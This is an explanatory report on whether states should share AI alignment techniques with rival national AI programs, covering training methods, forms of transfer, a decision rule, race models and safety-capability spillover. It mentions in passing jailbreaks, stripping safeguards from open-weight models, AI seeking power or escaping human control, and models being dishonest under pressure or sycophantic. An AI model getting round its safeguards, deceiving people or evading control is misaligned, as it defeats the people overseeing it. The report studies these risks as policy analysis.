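# Publishing and transferring AI alignment techniques to rival national AI programs

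## What can be handed to a rival, and how AI models are made safe

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system behave as its developer intends and avoid serious harm. The United States and China are the leaders in AI and compete over it, and an accident with either country's systems could do damage well beyond its borders. Should a state that fears such an accident give its alignment techniques to a rival program? A rival program here means AI development in a competing state, whether by companies, universities or the government.

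*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that every state has a reason to spread solutions to alignment, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. The Cold War offers a partial precedent, since the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, draws the same parallel but also gives reasons for caution. A method shared for safety may make the rival's AI better at other things too (capability spillover). Sharing may also lead to risk compensation, in which a country with better "seatbelts and brakes" takes more risks because each step seems safer.

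Whether the benefit outweighs these worries depends a good deal on what a government shares. No single part of an AI system makes it safe, so a government can't transfer safety by sending a rival one component.

### How a language model is trained

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a program that uses them to guess the next token in a text. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights.

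The weights start out random. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that came next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for a probability of 1%. An automatic procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and the cycle repeats over trillions of words.

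After its initial training, a model can continue any text, but it may not answer a question. Asked how to bake bread, it may produce four more questions about bread, because web pages often list questions together. Post-training, the later training that shapes how the model behaves, turns it into an assistant. The model a developer starts further training from is called the base model, and very different models can be built on the same base. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot built the model of that name on the same base as Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026, and changed mainly the post-training.

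Developers can make a model safer at any of these stages or afterwards. For example, a user might ask the model for a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw in someone's software to break into a computer.

The developer can start by removing pages that teach exploit-writing from the pre-training text. Prompts can't easily extract knowledge that the model never learned. But people who defend computers need the same knowledge, and a good programmer, human or AI, can work some of it out from ordinary material. The developer must also make this choice before the most expensive part of training, so undoing a mistake costs a lot.

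Post-training usually begins with demonstrations. People write good answers to sample requests, including a refusal to write the exploit, perhaps with an offer to help fix the flaw. The model then trains on these answers using the same next-word prediction.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that comparing two answers is quicker than writing a good one. People see two answers and pick the better one, and the developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. In the standard version, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). That is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A leads by one point. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers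 more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

RLHF therefore rewards what raters like, even when they have missed a flaw. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure adversaries about its AI, notes that the method sometimes fails to produce the behaviour its developers intended. The rules are also vague, because they are implicit in thousands of separate human judgements. To make them explicit, the developer can write the principles down in a constitution, or model specification, and have an AI model judge answers against them in place of some or all of the raters. The developer can then give a model a different character by changing the document and keeping most of the training process the same.

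All of these methods change the model's own weights. A guard classifier is a separate model that reads the prompt, the answer or both and labels them as allowed or forbidden under a written policy, so that the developer's system can block a forbidden answer before the user sees it. It can catch some jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safety training forbids, but it gives no protection when someone else runs the main model without it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, made a similar point when it assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. CAISI noted that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks.

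Last comes testing before release, often with an evaluation framework, software that runs tests on a model and scores the results. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, after its launch but before the planned release of its weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) they describe giving it 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never got as far as running code of its own choice on the target, where the strongest models managed it on 20 of the 41 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. (The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so this compares skill and says little about caution.)

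A test can lead a developer to change a model. Maier relates that, by Moonshot's own account, the company measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. The model still had considerable ability after the reduction. Britain's AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it performed about as well as a leading American model of June 2026 on three simulated computer networks.

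### Six forms of transfer

A state or company can hand over safety work in more or less finished form. From the least complete to the most:

1. An idea in a paper. The recipient learns that a method exists and roughly how it works. It must supply the engineers, the data, the raters, the computing power and a good deal of trial and error over details the paper left out. For a simple device an idea may be enough. Early versions of the Cold War nuclear locks were easy to explain without giving away weapons secrets, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out.

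2. Expert advice. This adds what papers tend to omit, such as what failed and how to read an odd test result. It travels through visits, joint research and Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different states. The recipient still does all the building. Advice can also keep away from technical matters altogether. RAND prefers subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, and there the United States might be the pupil: as of January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting.

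3. Code. Training scripts or an evaluation framework such as UK AISI's Inspect spare the recipient months of engineering. It needs its own model, data and machines, and people able to check the code for a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

4. Data. This could be demonstrations, human comparisons of answers, or dangerous requests paired with proper refusals. The recipient skips much of the human labour and supplies the base model and the training run. It also takes on the raters' opinions of what a good answer is, unless it goes through the data and changes them.

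5. Model outputs. The recipient puts questions to a finished model and trains its own model on the answers, a process known as distillation. It must bring a base model, the questions and the computing power, but it need not understand the safety method at all.

6. Weights. Here the recipient gets a whole model with the safety training already in it. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives a few lines of commands for loading the model and putting it to work. The hard part is the hardware, since 2.8 trillion weights take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. The recipient must also replace any guard classifier that the developer ran around the model, though a developer can hand over the classifier's weights as well.

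Releasing a model's weights is the most complete form of transfer but also the least binding, because, as AISI notes, others can strip out the model's safeguards and nobody can recall it. Weights also do little for the models that the rival trains itself. A laboratory may download a well-behaved model, but its own next model, built from a different base, may be as unsafe as before. A paper on a training method transfers much less, yet a competent laboratory can apply the method to everything it builds. If the sender is worried about an accident with the rival's most advanced system, less complete forms of transfer, such as papers, may matter more than released weights.

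### Sharing, publishing and copying

Someone can give any of these things to a rival or publish it for everyone, or the rival can take it without permission.

In a deliberate transfer, the sender picks the recipient and can hold parts back or ask for something in return. Publication gives up most of that control. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that states should accept this and publish their alignment code, training procedures and tests in full. It claims that this would make adversaries safer while the publisher keeps its lead, because alignment methods do not help anyone train bigger models. The post concedes that RLHF improves both safety and capability, and suggests leaving out the details that matter for capability. This would make the release less useful, because a training procedure without its working details is closer to an idea in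 a paper than to code, and the rival has to fill the gaps.

When a rival copies a model without permission, the owner has no say in which parts are copied. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports accusations of intellectual property theft and new threats from the Trump administration as Chinese models caught up. A copier who wants an American model's coding skill has no particular reason to keep its refusals. Training on another model's answers may be a gift, a use that a public licence allows, or a breach of the owner's terms. The technical act can be identical in all these cases, but they differ in who decided which parts to transfer.

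### Obedience and harm to others

"Alignment" can cover two aims, and a system can easily achieve one without the other. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls them direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it accomplishes its operator's goals. Social alignment concerns its effects on wider groups, including harm to outsiders. Better engineering can do much to improve direct alignment, but social alignment also needs rules and enforcement, because what benefits the operator may hurt everyone else.

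A model that writes a flawless exploit for the military unit that runs it is perfectly obedient, but it endangers the owner of the target. RLHF can train a model to obey its operator or to avoid harming others. RAND observes that it can teach a model to favour freedom and equality, or equally Chinese Communist Party ideology.

A rival may want only the techniques that make AI models obey their operators, which narrows the argument for sharing. Rendall and colleagues describe an interest in nobody losing control of AI, which would be a failure of obedience. A rival should be willing to accept help with preventing that failure, and the help should make it less likely. But it would not stop a government from using a well-controlled system against its neighbours, and might make that system more dependable.

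It is less clear whether Chinese developers want only obedience. Kimi K3's safeguards let it attempt exploits. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did the same, and that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. But Moonshot has decided to reduce its next model's hacking ability, which no developer would do for obedience alone. Self-interest probably varies with the danger, since an engineered disease would spread across borders, while a break-in at a foreign company might trouble Beijing very little.

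### How close the two countries are

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the American frontier, judging by public releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a proprietary model first matched the open-weight model's score on an index built for comparing models over time. By this measure, the Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be longer because the measure excludes models that laboratories have not released.

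Other measures mostly show a wider gap. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months. On hacking tasks, AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and its later results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take hold.

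Whether China is three months behind or eight, its researchers can fill in most of what a paper or a piece of code leaves out. RAND grants that they would probably discover most of the same technical secrets eventually, so withholding them may only delay China. But it adds that a lead of even a few months could matter a great deal if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

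## When a rival's safety is worth paying for

Preventing an accident abroad is worth something to the country that gives a safety method away, but so is a lead in AI. A short formula helps compare the two and shows the source of disagreements about sharing.

### A decision rule

The rule covers one method, one sharer and one rival.

- *p* is the probability that the rival's system causes a catastrophe if the rival does not have the method.
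- *L* is the sharer's loss from that catastrophe, in any unit.
- *s* is the fraction by which the method cuts the risk, for a given amount of deployment.
- *r* is the fraction by which the rival deploys more because it feels safer. This is risk compensation.
- *C* is the cost to the sharer of any capability the rival gains.

Without the method, the sharer's expected loss is L × p. With it, each use of the system carries only 1 − s of the old risk, but there are 1 + r times as many uses, so the expected loss becomes L × p × (1 − s)(1 + r). The sharer gains the difference and pays C:

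net gain = L × p × [1 − (1 − s)(1 + r)] − C

Take some invented numbers: p = 4%, L = 100, s = 25% and C = 0.2. The expected loss before sharing is 4.

| Extra deployment (r) | Chance of catastrophe after sharing | Net gain to the sharer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 3.6% | 0.2 |
| 40% | 4.2% | −0.4 |

In the last row, the rival has a better method but is more dangerous than before. Risk compensation cancels the whole safety gain when (1 − s)(1 + r) = 1, or r = s/(1 − s), which is one third in this example. Sharing stops being worthwhile at a slightly lower r, about 27%, because the safety gain must also offset C.

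The threshold rises steeply with s. If a method cuts risk by 10%, an 11% rise in deployment cancels the benefit. At 50% the rival would have to double its deployment, and at 90% it would have to deploy ten times as much. Increased deployment is therefore less likely to cancel a large improvement than a small one.

The rule treats all deployment as equally risky. This simplification matters a lot because a rival that trusts its AI more may put it in charge of weapons or power grids, where a little extra use adds a lot of risk, so r is better understood as the growth in dangerous use than as a count of users.

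The rival may also ignore the method, or may have been about to discover it. Let *a* be the chance that the rival adopts the method, and *f* the chance that it would have found the method anyway. If the capability gain comes only with adoption, the sharer multiplies the whole net gain by a × (1 − f). With a = 50% and f = 40% (also invented figures), the multiplier is 0.3, and the three results shrink to 0.24, 0.06 and −0.12. The multiplier doesn't turn a net gain into a net loss or the reverse, but a small gain may no longer justify the work of the engineers and lawyers who prepare the transfer.

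Sharing is worth less if the rival can use the method's capability gains without its safety benefits. The sharer then incurs C whether or not the rival adopts the method as intended, and the net gain is (1 − f) × {a × L × p × [1 − (1 − s)(1 + r)] − C}. With r = 20% and the other numbers unchanged, the net gain is exactly zero.

A rival that would have found a method anyway would usually have found it later. Applying the rule therefore means weighing the few months' lead that RAND values against the higher risk the rival runs during those months without the method. If AI progress speeds up enough to make a short lead valuable, it probably also makes a few months of unsafe operation more dangerous.

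### How much to share

Sheehan (2026) proposes a rough test in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the wider approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces risk for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two share information on emerging threats and on ways to detect and limit dangerous abilities. The approach doesn't require binding agreements, though they would be a bonus.

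With the numbers above and no risk compensation, Sheehan's technique has a safety benefit of 1, so sharing it is worthwhile if a 2% capability gain harms the sharer by less than that. If the rival deploys 20% more, the limit falls to 0.4. A ratio of safety to capability can't settle the matter alone, because it also leaves out how dangerous the rival was to begin with. If p were 0.4% instead of 4%, the benefit would be only 0.1, and the same technique would not be worth sharing at C = 0.2.

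Sheehan most wants the two countries to share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape human control. This is delicate because designing a test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. Where the technical details are too risky to share, Sheehan would have the experts discuss broader approaches to testing.

The rule leaves out a second purpose of the exchange, which is to learn how seriously the rival takes the dangers of AI. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions assume that it has none, which gives them a reason to cut corners themselves. Sheehan does not expect the two sides to trust each other's promises, but each side can usually tell from a long conversation whether the other's experts have thought seriously about a danger. That knowledge could lower the risk from the sharing country's own AI as well as the rival's.

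RAND, which prefers to keep to non-technical subjects, describes several ways safer Chinese AI could hurt the United States. China might become a stronger competitor, which belongs under C. The others are forms of risk compensation. China might put "marginally safer but still unreliable" systems into military use, where they could set off a crisis, or into other critical roles where an accident could spread beyond China's borders.

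Keeping to non-technical subjects mainly addresses C. RAND concedes that advice on some of these subjects could have the same "seatbelts and brakes" effect as a technical method. If such advice reduces risk by less than a technical method does, a smaller increase in deployment is enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose a better incident-reporting system cuts the risk by 5% and adds no capability. In the invented example, it is worth 0.2 to the sharer, and a rise in deployment of just over 5% cancels that gain.

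The choice can depend on the recipient, as RAND's comparison of two Cold War cases shows. The United States shared its nuclear locks, known as permissive action links, with the Soviet Union but withheld them from Pakistan. This was partly because American policymakers feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so increase the overall risk. In effect, they feared that r would exceed s/(1 − s). RAND adds that American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before, while a lack of earlier contact made sharing with Pakistan harder.

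*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, the LessWrong proposal for full publication, is at the other end of the range. It describes publishing as giving up one second of lead time to gain ten minutes on the doomsday clock, which in the rule's terms puts C close to zero. Where a method also adds capability, the post argues that losing a little lead time is better than having every country develop its methods in secret. It also argues that openness benefits the publisher by helping to attract researchers, who like to publish.

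The proposal is weaker on risk compensation, which it does not discuss. It also predicts that state agencies will resist publication, and relies on democratic institutions to force them to publish. Its examples are freedom of information law, inspectors general and congressional oversight, all American. It is hard to see what would force publication in Beijing, so the plan might produce a one-way transfer. That could still be worth making, since the rule does not require the rival to give anything back.

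There is some agreement on sharing selectively. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from several regions, says all countries and companies have an interest in sharing "certain safety information" even with competitors. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety while competing for customers. The agenda includes risk evaluations among the information that might be shared, but RAND warns that a developer could use a test of hacking skill to train that skill. People who agree on selective sharing can therefore still disagree about whether to share a particular piece of software.

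### The case against making a rival's AI obedient

Sharing can be costly even when the rival's model gains no skill, because an obedient model makes a more dependable weapon.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The paper considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as future AI that surpasses humans in virtually all mental abilities. An AGI with goals its designers did not intend may seek power and end up disempowering humanity. If it instead does what its operators want, a small group of people could use it to dominate everyone else. Successful alignment makes this second catastrophe possible, because a group can't use an AGI to take over if the system won't follow their plan.

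These two researchers, with a third, argued in the paper on the "triple risk" of an AI race that every state has a reason to spread solutions to alignment. The positions are compatible, but the rule should count separately the risk of what a rival will do with a well-controlled system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the method raises the chance of the rival using AI to dominate the sharer from 2% to 3%, and that domination would also be a loss of 100. The extra expected loss is 1, which cancels the full safety benefit even with no risk compensation. After subtracting C, the sharer is 0.2 worse off than if it had kept the method to itself.

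The weight this trade-off deserves depends on how capable the AI systems are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it may also exist for today's AI, with both dangers less severe. They also think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid raising the risk of misuse, and they favour work on robustness, on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, and above all on good governance. This is a reason for anyone sharing alignment techniques to choose them carefully, and to be more reluctant to share as systems approach the point where one country could use them to overpower another.

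### What race models say about safer technology

The decision rule takes r as given. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) derive the extra risk-taking from the choices of two competing states.

In their model, each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology, and a fixed chance of moving up a level after each round. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, so waiting can make sense. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Since *e* is always below 1, both states would rather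 lose the race than suffer a disaster.

In one of the paper's examples, the leader is at the second level, the laggard is at the first, and enmity is a fairly low 0.3. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both choose the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds back while behind, but both deploy their most powerful version if it catches up. Below 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

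Now suppose that scientists share a method that cuts the danger of each use of the most powerful version by more than a quarter, from 22% to 16%. But if we work through the model with the paper's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. This assumes, as the paper does, that the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour open to them. Once the danger of each use is below the 17% threshold, the states have no more caution to lose, so further safety improvements reduce the overall danger almost one for one.

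Greater hostility makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes safety improvements more likely to help, because bitter rivals are already willing to deploy risky systems. By this logic, risk compensation is less of a concern when a country helps an enemy than when it helps a mild competitor. But an enemy's capability gains also do more harm, so hostility raises C as well as lowering r.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers had held back from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade those powers to go ahead while much of the danger remained.

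Sharing safety techniques is unlikely to make things worse, according to a related model that the group Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive tool with Trager. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that this outcome requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. A more common danger is that competing developers all use the extra safety margin to build more powerful AI, which returns the risk to where it started. Small improvements help most when developers are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, since they have little room to become more reckless.

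Which situation Chinese laboratories are in is unclear. Moonshot decided to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that at least one of them withholds some capability, and a better safeguard might lead it to withhold less. None of these models estimates r for a real country.

Sharing a method may also reveal how advanced the sharer is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models the effects of rivals learning about each other's capabilities, though it doesn't let them transfer safety methods. Two states start with randomly assigned capabilities, and each decides how much effort to put into safety, which reduces its performance by the same amount. The better performer is more likely to win, and the winner's safety effort determines the chance of disaster. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a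 small lead in performance improves the odds of winning.

The states compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety sharply to get ahead if they learn that they are close. In a fully decisive race, the better performer always wins. If enmity is 0.9 in such a race and the capability gap is 0.45, the leader chooses a level of safety that gives it a 50% chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. With a gap of 0.09, that chance falls to 10%. Open information is more dangerous than secrecy only when races are highly decisive, which Emery-Xu and colleagues associate with late stages and well-understood technology. It is safer than secrecy when races are less decisive.

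They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, so the United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This supports Sheehan's case for letting each side see what the other is doing. So does a 2026 result by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), that hidden capabilities make it harder for two competing firms to keep to a slower pace. But the United States and China are only months apart in AI, and if both come to think a small lead will decide the contest, openness about capabilities could do harm.

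Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which either the winner's or the loser's technology can cause a disaster. This is closer to AI, since both countries run their systems whoever is ahead. In these races, both states spend less on safety, because each pays the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. When neither state knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9, and both sides' precautions count equally, spending falls to 55% of its former level, unless it was at the maximum. A free method could help by making precautions cheaper, though Emery-Xu and colleagues do not test this.

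A newer model gives some reason to think r could even be negative. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability passes the safe point, the most that this knowledge can handle. When the firms are equally advanced, they both pause if they are only a little beyond the safe point and race if they are far beyond it. The model does not include a sudden addition to safety knowledge, but if a published method moved the safe point forward, two racing firms might then be close enough to it to prefer a pause.

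Even capability spillover can reduce risk as well as increase it. Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is high and a lagging state's older technology still gives it a fair chance of winning, that state cuts corners on safety while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up.

 

People showed a similar tendency in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development over safe development. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. But Stafford and colleagues find that catching up makes the race more dangerous when enmity is moderate or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance. They caution against treating their results as advice to narrow or widen the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

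A sharer could also try to limit r directly by asking for restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that shares some of its discoveries while the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear help to states that forgo the bomb. Such a deal can hold without an outside enforcer because the shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. Cash would not have this effect, because a leader that had pulled far enough ahead could stop paying. When the prize for winning is large, though, the deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

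Sheehan rejects trading looser American controls on chip exports for a Chinese promise to do more safety work, because a government that takes up safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Stafford and Trager's laggard has an easier promise to keep, since it only has to refrain from building something.

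## How safety methods can make AI more capable

In the decision rule, C is the harm to the sharer when a safety method also makes the rival's AI more capable. Some methods have a lot of this capability spillover and others have almost none.

### A model that does what people want is more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example. OpenAI's GPT-3 often failed to follow users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team tried to fix this. The team hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and applied RLHF with tens of thousands of prompts.

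The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks that called for using only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful.

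These improvements came from the same training. GPT-3 already had much of the knowledge it needed, and RLHF trained it to apply that knowledge to the user's request. A rival that adopted the method for safety would also get a better product without building a bigger model.

Alignment researchers still disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI. Critics point to ChatGPT, which drew heavy investment into the field after its release in 2022. Defenders reply that training on good demonstrations works nearly as well, and that someone would soon have used RLHF anyway. In other words, they think *f* was high. It is certainly high now, since every serious laboratory knows about RLHF and explaining it to a Chinese laboratory would reveal nothing new. The disagreement matters for the next post-training method, while other laboratories don't yet have it.

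### A test can become training material

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them, and a test of a dangerous skill supplies both. Suppose a government writes 200 hacking tasks for testing models, with a program that checks whether the model broke in. A developer who wants a model that hacks better can train it on the same tasks, letting it attempt each one thousands of times and rewarding the successes. If the tasks are varied enough, the model gets better at hacking in general.

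The developer can benefit even without training on the tasks. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a numerical test of a dangerous ability can guide anyone trying to build that ability, because it shows which changes help. Testers also develop elicitation techniques, which are ways to get the best possible performance from a model, and these are useful outside the test. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have this in their standing instructions.

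Tests of weapons-related skills can also teach those skills to people. The questions in a biological test show which steps experts consider difficult, and the answer key may explain how to get past them. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking abilities can contain a lot of specialist knowledge. A study of how AI might attack a country's computer networks could require a detailed description of those networks, which a rival could use without any AI.

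### Studying a model's insides can suggest a better design

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. It can make AI more capable when someone finds a mechanism that makes one design work well and builds something similar into another.

Interpretability research helped shape H3, a 2022 architecture that its designers hoped would handle longer texts than the transformer, the design behind most language models. Researchers had found small mechanisms in transformers that continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, such a mechanism helps the model predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" comes up again. H3's designers built simple tasks to test this kind of recall, found that earlier alternatives to the transformer did badly on them, and designed H3 to fix the weakness.

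*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay hosted by Stanford University, says that long study of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words, led to "numerous fundamental improvements". But it concedes that much of this study may have been looser and more ad hoc than the work usually called interpretability. Those who doubt that safety research will spill over into capabilities also argue that few ideas from interpretability have lasted in the largest models. Even one lasting idea could matter a lot, however, and the person publishing a finding may not foresee how someone else will use it.

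### Measuring the spillover

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure how closely safety and capability are correlated. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers first calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test's results to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results that varied most between models. This sum was the capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the results. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model of the time, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

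They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
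|---|---|---|
| People would like the answers | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| The model knows everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| It answers hard questions used in oversight research | GPQA | 77.7% |
| It understands long texts used in oversight research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| It resists jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
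| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests rose largely in line with models' general capability. A developer can therefore expect to improve those scores just by training a bigger model, and can advertise the improvement as progress on safety.

A high correlation describes a test across many models, while C depends on what one method does to one model. For example, a developer might train a model to stop repeating common misconceptions without changing its mathematical ability. Newer models have also usually had both more safety work and more computing power, which could produce a correlation even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues themselves say that a low correlation doesn't make a test good.

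The figures are more useful for estimating *f*, the chance that the rival achieves the same result without help. If models avoid more misconceptions as they grow, a rival that keeps building bigger models will get much of that benefit on its own. It can't count on scale to make its models resist jailbreaks. To make a difference, a sharer should probably start with safety problems that scale doesn't solve.

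To measure spillover from a particular method, a developer has to train the same base model with and without it. Ouyang and colleagues did roughly this with GPT-3, and their results show that the choice of measure can mislead. RLHF at first made the model worse on several standard tests, a loss they call an "alignment tax", though they greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original pre-training into the process. One of those tests, HellaSwag, is among the 12 in Ren and colleagues' capability score. Judged by that test alone, RLHF would have seemed to reduce capability, even though people much preferred the resulting model.

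How much a calibration test also rewards accuracy depends on its scoring formula. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so it is zero both for a model that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure, and for one that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration on which lower is better, adds a term equal to the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong, which gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24. Ren and colleagues found that models' Brier results had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, against 20.1% for calibration error.

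*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates two things that older tests mixed together: accuracy, which is getting the facts right, and honesty, which is not stating something the model itself believes is false. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest under pressure. Training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that scores on several kinds of safety test correlated more strongly with capability than with each other. In one question from BBQ, a popular test of bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A prejudiced model may choose John, but so may one that reasons badly, and models'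 accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their reasoning scores than with other measures of bias. A test's format also predicted the models' rankings better than its subject did. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability in these comparisons, and they caution that safety may simply have many aspects.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) supports a similar view with results from eight safety tests and up to 192 models. A single safety factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three factors, covering strictness in refusing, truthfulness and harm that depends on context, explained 77%. A method may therefore improve one kind of safety and do nothing for another, so the *s* in the decision rule is a simplification.

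The evidence is thinner for AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, and correlations from only a few models are unreliable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied a test in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20 models.

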